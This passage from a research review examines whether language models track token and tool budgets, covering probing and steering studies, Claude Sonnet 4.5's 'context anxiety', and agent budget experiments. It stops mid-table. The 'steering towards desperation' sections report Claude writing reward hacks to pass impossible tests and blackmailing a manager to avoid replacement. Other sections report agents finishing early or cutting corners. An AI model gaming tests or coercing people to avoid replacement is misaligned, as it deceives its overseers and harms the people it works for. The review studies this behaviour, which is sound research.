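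Steering at the other layers had much less regular effects. At layer 8, a push towards "more to come" made answers shorter at +4, but at +8 it made 82.5% of them run to the cutoff. At layer 16, going from −8 to −12 made answers longer again, from 58 tokens to 318. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of ±8 after seeing these results, so the smooth curve is weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted it.

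They checked the quality of the steered answers by scoring how improbable the text was under the unedited model, but didn't measure whether the answers were correct. The score detects gibberish, such as the 22-token answers at layer 8, but can miss repetitive text, which is easy to predict. At layer 16 and a strength of +8, almost every answer ran to the cutoff, yet the score was 0.27, not far from the 0.18 of unsteered text.

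Failed answers complicate measurements of length. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which also steers reasoning length, excludes them from its length figures and reports the failure rate separately. It warns that steering towards wordiness can cause more failures and that failed answers can be unusually long. Including them may therefore inflate the average length, but excluding them makes the average depend on which answers did not fail.

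### Why the unedited model may not consult the forecast

A model stops when it picks the token that ends its answer, which it can do without estimating how many tokens are left. For example, having just written "so the total is 36" makes the end token more likely and also lets a probe predict that little text will follow. The direction the probe finds could then be a mixture of signs that the answer is nearly complete. Adding or subtracting that direction would change the answer's length even if the network never computed how many tokens were left.

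Merzouk and colleagues carefully avoid the word "plan" for their results. At layer 24, negative steering strengths shorten answers and positive ones lengthen them, which supports their case, but a comparison with random directions is still missing.

Steering along a random direction can also change what a model writes, so this comparison matters. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in stories written by an OLMo model, a random direction reduced the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths. The probe's direction had a larger effect, differing from the random one by 18 to 34 points. Nobody knows how much a random direction changes answer length.

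A random direction may also be too weak a baseline. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task, and compared them with other vectors of the same magnitude. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four others exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54, which was above a random vector's 0.18 but below the 0.61 to 0.67 scored by three vectors with some structure of their own. The vectors were also much larger than the changes that occur naturally in these models. For output length, a suitable structured comparison might be a direction for confidence or for a terse style.

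To show that the model uses the forecast, researchers would have to intervene on the forecast's natural variation. They could take two unedited answers that have reached the same position but have different predicted remaining lengths, swap only the component that encodes the prediction, and see whether the first answer now ends when the second would have. Deleting the component could also work if they remove every copy, but Jiang found that removing a single probe direction often leaves some behind.

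### Length forecasts before reasoning starts

Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning before their final answer, and special tokens mark its beginning and end. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes at the opening token to predict the passage's length. On competition mathematics, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was over 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

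At the first token the model has written nothing, so the remaining output equals the total. A high correlation between predicted and actual length at that point can come from recognising the type of problem or its difficulty. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that such task-specific factors can confound length predictions from early hidden states. In its tests, a precise plan for the whole reasoning didn't emerge early, and hidden states carried little information about the path beyond the next few tokens.

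Sheng and colleagues built their steering vector directly from problem difficulty. They subtracted the average activation for the easiest problems from the average for each of four harder levels. The four differences pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities around 0.99) and were longer for levels that needed more tokens. Subtracting a fraction of the average difference from the models' activations shortened the reasoning and generally made the models less accurate. Adding it lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Beyond a certain steering strength, the gains stopped or turned into losses.

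The vector works largely by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning. Subtracting the vector raised that score and adding it lowered the score, with much smaller effects on randomly chosen tokens. The length of the final answer stayed the same. These results fit a model that determines at each point whether to continue and is less likely to stop on problems that look hard. They would also fit a model that fixes the number of tokens in advance, but the experiment doesn't favour that explanation.

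### Relative progress and the pull of position

Other probes predict what fraction of its reasoning a model has completed. For a trace of $T$ tokens, the label at token $t$ is $t/T$. A model that is 60% of the way through may have used 600 tokens or 6,000, so this label doesn't measure the amount used either.

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided a model's progress through its reasoning into ten equal ranges and trained linear probes to predict the current range in three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On reasoning longer than the 16,000 tokens seen in training, their accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. The researchers warn that the labels partly reflect token position and expected length, so the result isn't conclusive evidence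 that the models track progress.

Their baselines justify the warning. One ignores the content and divides the current position by the average length of reasoning on that dataset. For Qwen3-0.6B on ordinary-length traces, this baseline was off by 23.7 percentage points, while the best probe was off by 19.2 and the worst by 30.1. For DeepScaleR-1.5B on long traces, the baseline was off by 31.7 points and the best probe by 32.0, although there were only 36 such traces.

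Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to write their progress into the reasoning as a percentage. The best version of Qwen3-4B was off by 16 percentage points on mathematics. To find out how much of this error was unavoidable, they stopped the original models partway and let them finish eight times from the same point. In Qwen3-4B, the progress implied by these continuations varied by only 2.7 points on average, so most of the error wasn't due to chance.

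Once a model has written "40%", it can read that figure later and extrapolate, much as an agent could with a ledger. Deleting the earlier reports made almost no difference for Qwen3-0.6B, but it reduced the error of one version of DeepScaleR from 32 points to 23.

### Pushing a model towards the end of its reasoning

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, fitted a linear probe for relative progress to the last hidden layer of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They call its weights the "thinking progress vector". Adding a multiple of this vector while the model reasons shortens its reasoning. In one example, the model used just over a sixth as many tokens and reached the same correct answer.

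The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version did on 420 competition problems when the software cut off its output at different lengths. The prompt didn't mention the cutoff. The number of wrong answers is the number of answers the model gave minus the number it got right.

| | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36 right, 2 wrong | 154 right, 2 wrong | 278 right, 2 wrong |
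| Progress vector | 100 right, 6 wrong | 201 right, 12 wrong | 284 right, 12 wrong |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 53 right, 6 wrong | 211 right, 3 wrong | 316 right, 5 wrong |
| Both | 148 right, 12 wrong | 256 right, 34 wrong | 300 right, 37 wrong |

With a tight cutoff, the vector helps a lot because the unedited model rarely reaches an answer. At 2,048 tokens the advantage almost disappears. Asking for brevity works better there, and adding the vector to that request reduces the number of correct answers by 16. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version got 102 problems right with the vector and 112 without it at that length. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the error rate didn't change, but their counts show several times as many wrong answers at the two longer cutoffs, so some of the shortened reasoning evidently ended too soon.

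They take the effect on length as support for their view that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. The place of the edit makes this hard to accept. They deliberately made it after all the attention layers, so that it wouldn't disturb the cache. All that remains after that point is the conversion of the hidden state $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, this is multiplication by a fixed matrix $U$:

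$$U(h + \alpha\theta) = Uh + \alpha\,U\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the progress vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The extra term, $\alpha\,U\theta$, is the same at every step, so the edit is a constant preference for some words over others, and no later computation could use an estimate of progress. The edit probably favours words like "right", "so" and "okay", which raised the predicted progress, over "again", "hmm" and "wait", which lowered it most. A model that is less likely to write "wait" will reconsider less often and finish earlier.

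Edits inside the network are more informative. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a path in the activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen that makes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning, whatever its length. Stretching or compressing this path changed how much the models wrote. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for it made the output significantly longer, which is some evidence that those heads help determine when the unedited models stop. But when the researchers replaced the natural path with an artificial one that turned at a constant speed, the models' reasoning collapsed. They infer that the same part of the activations also holds numerical content. Disabling the heads might therefore lengthen the output by damaging the arithmetic, without affecting any representation of progress.

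### Completed steps and the approach to an answer

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the probes in this group that come closest to measuring how much has been used. They asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their steps, and trained a classifier for each step number on the hidden state just before the next step began. The classifier for the first step was over 99% accurate at every layer. Classifiers for later steps also exceeded 90%, but only at deeper layers.

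The text contains the numbers, though, so the model could be reading "Step 3" and preparing to write "Step 4". Sun and colleagues therefore applied the same classifiers to answers without step numbers, using paragraph breaks and similar boundaries instead. At the best layer, accuracy was still above 80%, compared with 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. This rules out the explanation that the model simply copies the printed number, at least for answers in plain paragraphs.

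A probe that predicts the step number could be relying on token position, since the fifth step comes later in the text than the second. It could also be relying on content, because early steps tend to set up a problem and late ones to combine results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that longer outputs alter the measured path through activation space for mechanical reasons, so they correct for length before interpreting the path. The equivalent for step numbers would be to compare answers at the same token position, some after three long steps and others after five short ones.

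Sun and colleagues controlled length using the average difference between the model's state just before the final answer and its states before each step. Adding this difference moves the model's state towards the region where reasoning ends, and subtracting it moves the state away. Length changed fairly steadily up to a strength of 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about one percentage point up to 0.4. Fewer than 1% of answers looped at strengths up to 0.5, but above 0.8 the model fell into loops and repeated the content of its steps, so the extra length was no longer extra reasoning.

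This is better evidence of usable control than a change in length alone, because it includes measurements of accuracy and checks for loops. But the direction comes from the contrast between "about to answer" and "about to take another step", which a model can represent without representing how many steps it has taken or how many are left.

### Getting a used amount by subtraction

Suppose a model expects at the start to write 500 tokens. After 200 tokens it notices a mistake and expects to need another 400. Subtracting the new remainder from the original total gives 100, although the model has used 200. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) provides a way to account for the difference. If $L_k$ is the expected remaining length after step $k$ and $c_k$ is the number of tokens in that step, it defines the step's progress as

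$$p_k = L_{k-1} - L_k - c_k$$

This is positive if the step shortened the expected remainder by more than its own length. Adding up the steps and rearranging gives the used amount:

$$C_k = L_0 - L_k - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

In the example, the sum of the $p_i$ is $500 - 400 - 200 = -100$, so $C_k = 500 - 400 + 100 = 200$. The formula is right, but it requires a running total of all the revisions, so using it replaces the assumption that the model keeps one running total with the assumption that it keeps another.

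The subtraction works without this correction if both forecasts come from the same moment. After 200 tokens, the model's revised total is 600 and its remainder is 400, and the difference is 200. But the revised total is the tokens so far plus the remainder, so subtracting the remainder only recovers the position in the answer, which the total already included.

The same thing happens with probes. Put the hidden states from many answers into the rows of a matrix $H$, and fit one linear probe to the total lengths $T$ and another to the remainders $r$ by least squares. If the columns of $H$ are independent, the weights for any list of labels $y$ are $(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top y$, so

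$$w_T - w_r = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top (T - r) = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top t = w_t$$

The difference between the two probes is exactly the probe one would get by training on the position $t$ directly. Its success would add nothing to what researchers already know about how easily they can read position from a transformer. (The probes of Merzouk and colleagues wouldn't match this exactly. They trained them by gradient descent, and the one for the total reads only the end of the prompt, which leads back to the problem of revised forecasts.)

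A relative-progress probe does no better. If $p$ is the fraction of the output completed and $r$ is the number of tokens remaining, the model's position in tokens is $t = rp/(1-p)$. A model that is 60% done with 400 tokens left has written 600, but if the probe reads 70%, the formula gives 933. Ten points is a small error for these probes, so even the estimate of position would be poor.

If only an agent's own output counts against its allowance, the amount used can differ from the position. Researchers could then define the total and the remainder in tokens that count, but by the same algebra, subtracting the remainder probe from the total probe would give the same probe as training on the amount used. They could therefore train that probe directly and test it on histories of equal length.

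Points where a model writes "Wait" on discovering a mistake would be useful in such a test. The model then has more left to write and its relative progress falls, but the amount used rises by one token, as it does at any other point. Eisenstadt and colleagues show a case where the predicted progress drops as the model starts to solve a problem for the second time. A readout that jumps at a retraction therefore tracks the work ahead or the word itself, not the amount used.

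An agent with a limit would also have to compare how much output it still needs with how much it has left, and the existing probes leave out the cases where this matters most. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that hit the 1,024-token cutoff, because its full length is unknown. For Llama on OpenThoughts-1k, that removed 31% of the test answers and 37.5% of the training ones. These probes therefore don't test whether a model can tell that it is going to overrun.

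## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its sense of the context window

Unlike the models in those length studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was trained to take a limit into account. Its allowance is the context window, and the amount used is the number of tokens already in it. Engineers noticed that the model sometimes finished its work early as the window filled up, and interpretability researchers recorded its activations while it was writing about its token use. These observations could suggest that the model keeps an internal count, but it may only be reading the amount used, which Anthropic's software prints in its input.

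### The ledger in the prompt

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, describes a feature called context awareness, in which the company's servers add two kinds of message to the model's input. The system prompt, which comes before the conversation, includes the size of the window, 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the servers add a notice such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". The notice includes the remaining allowance, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

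The model therefore has a text record of its token use, and Anthropic trained it to use this record. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of the page that the training teaches Claude to persist with a task until the end "rather than guessing how many tokens remain".

The notices come only after tool calls. If the model writes 6,000 tokens after a notice, the latest figure is 6,000 tokens out of date, and the model would have to count those tokens itself to know the current total. This would be somewhat like Claude 3.5 Haiku counting characters since the last newline. No published experiment appears to show whether Sonnet 4.5 keeps such a count.

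The amount of the window used can also fall. When the user sends a new message, Anthropic's servers remove Sonnet 4.5's earlier reasoning from the history, and those tokens no longer count against the window. This makes a context window unlike an allowance of money or emails, where the amount used only rises.

Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these messages, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. For some newer models, developers can set a token budget for a whole job instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the servers insert throughout the conversation. In mid-2026 this feature was in beta on Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7.

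The countdown includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results and its answers. In the documentation's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check code for security problems. It uses 5,000 before its first tool result, then 6,800 and 7,200 in the next two turns, which leaves 81,000. The developer's program resends the whole history with every request, but the countdown includes each token only once. The budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it.

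### Finishing early

Cognition rebuilt Devin, its software-writing agent, for Sonnet 4.5. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly to close tasks. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". An instruction at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent it, so the engineers added reminders at the beginning and the end.

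Cognition also noticed that the model wrote more notes to itself near the end of the context window and ran more tool calls in parallel near the beginning. An agent might well do this whether or not it took its remaining allowance into account, since programmers also tend to read many files at the start of a job and write summaries at the end.

Anthropic also saw the model finish early. In its prompting advice, it warns that Claude may try to wrap up work near the context limit, and offers a sample prompt that tells it not to. In an article on harness design, the company reports that compaction alone didn't solve the problem with Sonnet 4.5. The engineers had to clear the window completely and start a new agent with a written handover.

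Compaction erases any total held only in the activations, so if the model still finished early afterward, the cause must have been in the new input. The shortened history may still have been long, or the summary may have read like the work of an agent about to stop. The article doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" for that model. Opus 4.5 isn't one of the two models that receive the usage notices, so it may have behaved differently because it had no printed total to react to, rather than because Anthropic had trained the habit away.

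### Changing the limit without changing the amount used

Cognition's engineers stopped the early finishing by switching on a beta version of the model with a window of one million tokens. They still kept actual use below 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally.

The earlier version of Anthropic's documentation helps explain why. The window size stated to the model depended on the configuration: 200,000 tokens by default, 500,000 for business customers of Anthropic's chat service and 1,000,000 for developers with beta access. Cognition had therefore changed the believed limit, on which the model's behaviour seems to be based, without changing the actual one. The table shows what this would mean for an agent that has used 180,000 tokens.

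| | Standard window | 1M window, use capped at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used amount | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Actual remaining allowance | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Limit stated to the model | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Remaining allowance implied by that limit | 20,000 | 820,000 |
| Behaviour, according to Cognition | Tends to finish early | Works normally |

The used amount and the token position are the same in both columns, so neither can explain the difference on its own. This counts against the idea that the model simply becomes hasty in long conversations. Its behaviour seems to depend on the stated limit, or on the remaining allowance that follows from it. But the comparison can't show how the model gets the used amount, because an agent that reads "820000 remaining" would act the same way as one that keeps its own count and compares it with a limit of a million.

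Cognition published no controlled data. It did not report how many times it ran either configuration or how often the model finished early in each, and its engineers were also changing their prompts. The beta version may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

Task budgets make a better experiment possible because a developer can state the remaining allowance directly, so two runs could have identical histories and differ only in the countdown. Anthropic warns developers about two effects of the stated allowance. If a developer's program mistakenly understates what remains, Claude finishes earlier than it needs to. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop partway. Anthropic doesn't say in the documentation how often either happens.

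If the actual limit is instead lower than the model believes, its answers may be cut off before they finish. *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, an independent test of 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5, provides weak evidence of this. When the software cut off answers at 250 tokens without telling the model, 82% of them were left incomplete. When the prompt mentioned a budget of about 500 tokens that nobody enforced, every answer passed the scoring. Each condition had only ten calls per task, and a program scored the answers by looking for expected patterns. The comparison is also unequal, since only the first group really had too little room. Still, the results are what one would expect if the model can plan around a limit in its input but not around one it has no way of knowing.

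### Guesses about tokens used and tokens needed

Cognition reported that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates", which seems to point to an internal count. This mistake is odd if the servers were printing the right figure after every tool call. An out-of-date notice can't explain it, because it would show too many tokens left.

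Cognition gives no examples, so the explanation remains unclear. The model may have repeated a printed figure correctly while Cognition counted differently, for example by leaving out tool definitions, which also take up space in the window. Or the model may have invented a figure, since it can produce a precise number without counting.

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the number of tokens in each of 50 inputs. On the longer inputs, the models kept giving the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. These look precise, but real counts wouldn't repeat like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which receives no usage notices, tended to guess too low. A model that underestimates how much it has used will overestimate how much is left, which is the opposite of what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5.

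Shao and colleagues then inserted the correct token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input. The models' estimates improved, and they improved more when the count came later. This would happen if a model started from the last printed count and guessed how many tokens followed it. Probes can often read token position from early layers, so the activations may contain the information, but the poor estimates suggest that these models can't turn it into a reliable answer.

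*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "context anxiety", for a problem with remaining need. The researchers gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up, claiming that the answer would be too long. By this measure, 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's failures were anxiety-driven, compared with 73.4% for the older Sonnet 3.7.

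After each model had answered, Igbinedion and colleagues asked it how many tokens its solution contained. The estimates were 24% too high on average when the model's reasoning had shown signs of context anxiety, and 19% too low when it hadn't. They conclude that models give up because they overestimate how much a task requires. However, because the models gave these estimates after answering, the estimates may not reflect what the models expected beforehand.

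Some of the anxiety in the models' reasoning may also have been justified. By the paper's figures, Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, or roughly 102,000 tokens for 12 disks, but their output limit was 64,000. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles, so 25 tokens may be too high. The language models used to classify reasoning as anxious were only moderately reliable. Compared with human annotators on 50 examples, they wrongly flagged 21% of the examples without anxiety and missed 20% of those with it.

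The study is about whether a model predicts that it will have enough room for its answer. The puzzles involved no tools or long history, so the results are little evidence about whether a model represents how much of its window it has used.

### The "desperate" vector at 501,000 tokens

Sonnet 4.5's activations also provide some evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's activations that represent emotions. They asked the model to write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, such as "desperate" or "calm". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. They stress that these vectors don't imply that the model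 feels anything.

One of the study's examples comes from a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through a job, the model writes in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient". At this point the "desperate" vector becomes more active and the "happy" vector less so. A caption in Anthropic's shorter summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes Claude noticing that it is "burning through its token budget".

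The model has just written the number down, so this isn't evidence of a hidden counter. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report where the number came from, but the model could have copied it from a usage notice. Their other experiments show that a stated number is enough to change how active these vectors are. In one, a user says they have taken the painkiller Tylenol, and the prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less. The model may react similarly to the words "501k tokens" when it still has work to do.

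The example is also a single passage that the researchers chose as an illustration. The vector isn't specific to tokens, since it also becomes more active when a user describes an eviction, when the model's code keeps failing its tests, and when an email assistant has only seven minutes left before its company restricts it. A high reading therefore can't show how much of the window the model has used.

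Researchers could look for a hidden count by comparing sessions of different lengths in which the model reads and writes the same usage figure, or none. If something in the activations still tracked the real length, it couldn't come from the text of the notice, though it might reflect token position. Researchers could also keep "501k tokens" and lower the stated limit from 1,000,000 to 520,000. A reaction to the amount used alone should stay the same, while a reaction to how little remains should become stronger.

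### Steering towards desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vector affects the model's behavior, using seven programming tasks with tests that no proper solution can pass. In one, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but the time limit for 100,000 numbers is about a fifth of what Python's built-in function needs. The numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can cheat by writing a function that checks a few of them and applies a formula. This function passes the tests but gives wrong sums for many other lists. Researchers call such a solution a reward hack.

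The table shows how often the model used reward hacks across the seven tasks. Steering strength is relative to the average size of the residual stream.

| Vector | Strength −0.1 | Strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

The unsteered model cheated 30% of the time when adding up a list. It always cheated when the researchers added the "desperate" vector or subtracted the "calm" vector at a strength of 0.05, and never when they did the reverse. In their example of steering towards "desperate", the model's text shows no sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" was easier to notice because the model began to write things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

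In a second test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, and in none with that vector subtracted. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so emotion vectors differ in their effects, even among negative emotions.

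Although none of these experiments set a token limit, together with the Claude Code example they suggest how context anxiety might work. A notice that few tokens remain could activate the "desperate" vector, which could then make the model more likely to take shortcuts. But only one passage supports the first step, and the evidence for the second comes from experiments with failing tests and threats of replacement.

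Anthropic could test both steps at once by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same job twice, once with a usage notice showing plenty of tokens left and once with a notice showing very few. If the model finished early only with the second notice, the researchers could repeat that run while subtracting the "desperate" vector. If it then worked normally, the vector would probably be part of the cause. If it still finished early, the number of tokens left must also affect the decision in some other way. In either case, the model would be reacting to a token count in its input.

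### States the model might recall when needed

The emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing. They don't follow one character's emotional state throughout a conversation. For example, if a text describes a calm friend and later refers to her, the "calm" vector becomes active again at that reference.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked separately for a persistent emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one of 15 emotions, and trained a probe to recognise the emotion from the model's activations while that character is speaking. Chance accuracy was 6.7%. The character shows the emotion in some dialogues, and in others hides it or talks about something unrelated.

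| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe seemed to work on dialogues outside its training data. But when the researchers applied it to a large collection of ordinary documents, even the highest readings were low, and the passages that produced them had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if the model has a persistent emotional state, it may represent that state nonlinearly, or hold it in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can recall it when needed.

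The same could be true of a used allowance. A model might have no readable total during most tokens and still retrieve one when it has to decide whether to act. Researchers should therefore probe the mail assistant just before it decides whether to send an email, as well as in the middle of a tool result.

But the failed search is not evidence that models lack persistent totals. A model may handle totals differently from emotions, because a total has to change with every counted event, while an emotion can stay the same for a whole conversation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe can read the character count throughout a line of text. Even if the suggestion about keys and values is right, a model could be either recounting or keeping a total, because those entries could record single emails or a running count.

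A simpler possibility for Sonnet 4.5 is that attention retrieves the digits of the latest usage notice. Researchers would have to remove the notices before looking for a count that the model keeps itself.

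## Search and coding agents under a token or tool budget

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use the token notices in its input. For most other agents, developers just add the amount used so far to the prompt and hope it changes the agent's behavior. It makes sense to check whether it does before looking for an internal total, because an agent that ignores a printed total would probably ignore an internal one too.

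### A counter that kept search agents searching

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents difficult questions and two tools, one to query a search engine and one to fetch the text of a web page. Each tool had its own allowance, usually 100 calls. A run ended when the agent answered or used up either allowance.

Some agents also had the Budget Tracker, a block of text that the harness adds after every tool result. It lists how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain, followed by the sentence "Make the best use of the available resources." At the start of a run, the tracker also includes advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels.

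The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without and with the tracker. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that are hard to find online, BrowseComp-ZH contains the same kind of questions in Chinese, and HLE-Search contains difficult academic questions.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
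| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. Some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all nine are in the same direction.

A second comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, shows what the agents did differently.

| | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Searches made | Pages fetched | Cost per question |
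|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls did as well as the agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But when both agents had a limit of 10 calls, the one with the tracker searched more, fetched nearly twice as many pages and spent 31% more. The tracker therefore made the agent use more of its allowance rather than making it more frugal.

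The tracker was useful because the agents tended to stop early. The agent without a tracker made an average of 14 searches out of the 100 available. Liu and colleagues explain that such agents stop because they think they have a good enough answer or are stuck, and because they don't know how many calls they have left.

The tracker combines the count with advice and an instruction, so it isn't clear which part helped. To test the effect of the count, researchers could falsify only that figure. After five searches, for example, the tracker could report either two or eight calls used out of ten. An agent that relies on the tracker should behave differently in the two cases. An agent that counts the calls in its own history might notice that both figures are wrong.

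### A counter that coding agents ignored

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports nearly the opposite result. Ramp sells corporate cards and spending-control software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents need outside spending controls.

In its experiments, GPT-5.4 fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported by software developers. The agent's only tool was a command line, and it had a budget of 50,000 tokens. Its prompt included a live counter of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded its budget.

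In over 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns hardly changed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, again without effect. It also added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never called it in over 5,000 turns.

A model can use a number without writing about it, so the agents' failure to mention their budget is weak evidence that they ignored it. Their unchanged spending is more informative, but Ramp gives no figures for it, so we can't tell how small a change the experiment would have detected. The most striking result is that the agents never used the tool for requesting more budget. Many runs reached the limit and would fail without more budget, so an agent tracking its counter had good reason to request it.

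Ramp next made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. Unlike the counter, the wording visibly affected the agent's behavior. However, the agent had little reason to stop, because that meant leaving the task unfinished.

In the last set of experiments, a separate model decided whether to approve more budget. It received the task, the number of tokens used, the files changed and the tests run. It scored 1 for approving a run that went on to succeed, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for refusing, so the best strategy was to approve when the chance of success was above ½. On 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget, six models made the right decision between 49% and 67% of the time. Ramp writes that four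 of them approved almost every request, but its table implies approval rates of only 53% to 59%.

When the prompt gave a probability of success specific to each task, all six models were right every time. They could compare a probability with ½, but they couldn't estimate it well from the state of the work. When a supposed colleague recommended the wrong decision, no model's accuracy was above 52%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell to 6%. Moving the decision to a second model therefore doesn't solve the problem, although software can still enforce a fixed limit.

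### Why one counter worked and the other didn't

The two experiments required opposite changes in behaviour. The search agents had spare calls and could benefit from using them, while the coding agent had to economise. A model trained to complete tasks may respond to reasons to keep working but not to reasons to stop. This can't be true of every model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes finished early as its context window filled up, but that model had special training with usage notices.

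Tool calls and tokens also differ as units. An agent can decide whether to make each tool call, but tokens accumulate with everything it reads and writes, and it may not know how much text a command will return until it has run it. An agent could therefore try to act on a token counter and still not know what to do differently.

The Budget Tracker included advice on how to act at each budget level. The coding agent received a warning and later a reason to save tokens, but no such advice. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so any of these differences could explain the results. A better comparison would use the same agent and vary whether the limit applies to tool calls or tokens, whether it is generous or tight, and whether the agent receives the advice.

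### Stating the remainder or leaving it to be calculated

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models track an allowance. They asked models to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other named things, and let them decide each time whether to search the web first. The prompt stated a total budget of $10,000, the price of a search, and how many questions had been answered and searches made so far.

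One version of the prompt also stated how many searches remained, while the other left the model to calculate this. For example, if a search costs $25, the budget allows 400 searches, so a model that has made 180 has 220 left. Wu and colleagues varied the price so that the budget would cover searches for between 1% and 100% of the questions. They recorded how many searches each model requested, without stopping it at the limit, to see whether it would regulate itself.

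The table summarises the results for the six open models.

| Model | Remainder stated | Remainder left to calculate |
|---|---|---|
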